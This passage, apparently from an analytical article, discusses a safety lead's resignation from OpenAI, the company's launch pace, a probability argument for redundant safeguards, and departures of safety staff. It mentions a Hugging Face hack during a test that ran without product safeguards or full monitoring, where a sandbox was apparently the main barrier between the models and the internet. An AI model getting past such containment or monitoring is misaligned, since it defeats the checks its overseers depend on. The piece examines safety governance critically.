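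He mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

Suppose each launch has a 10% chance of a serious failure that the company's tests miss. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A second, independent check that prevented half the failures would reduce it to about 46%. Microsoft can tolerate odds like these for ordinary coding mistakes, which it can correct in an update, but they are much too high if a single failure could be a large cyberattack.

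OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack suggests that it lacked redundant safeguards, which nuclear plants have because their designers expect some to fail. The test ran without the product safeguards, the monitoring did not cover all such runs, and the sandbox was apparently the main barrier between the models and the internet. The company has since added the missing layers of protection and calls the result "defense in depth" in its August post.

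Robinson knew about the August pauses and resigned anyway. He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, and repeated the complaint to NPR a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). If he is right, restoring a separate Preparedness team would not be enough, because its members would work to the same launch schedule. His argument is also a problem for Brockman, because a company that relies on everyone to take responsibility for safety depends on its culture even more than a company with strong independent checks does.

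OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety and security measures. That is true of the new monitoring and isolation, but the reply does not address Robinson's point about the pace of launches.

Some readers were more hostile. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, collects comments suggesting that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. The suggestion is reasonable, but shares could bias a critic in either direction. An employee who still holds shares loses money if his criticism hurts the company, while one who has sold them can speak without that risk. Another reader praised Robinson for treating safety as a practical subject with an existing literature.

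He left at a bad time for continuity. Heidecke, Achiam and the company's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had all gone within a few months, and Scandinaro had given up his post. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, Brockman told CNBC that departures from OpenAI were not unusual and only received more scrutiny. That scrutiny does explain why the public hears about each departure, but OpenAI was still losing people who knew about its earlier decisions while it was changing who was responsible for what.

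The company had also just dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. There is no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Achiam, who had left in July, said he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but that OpenAI should explain what kind of information had justified such a damaging step. His request matters for integrating safety researchers into product teams, where they often can only object. If they cannot tell which objections might get them fired, they will probably object less often.
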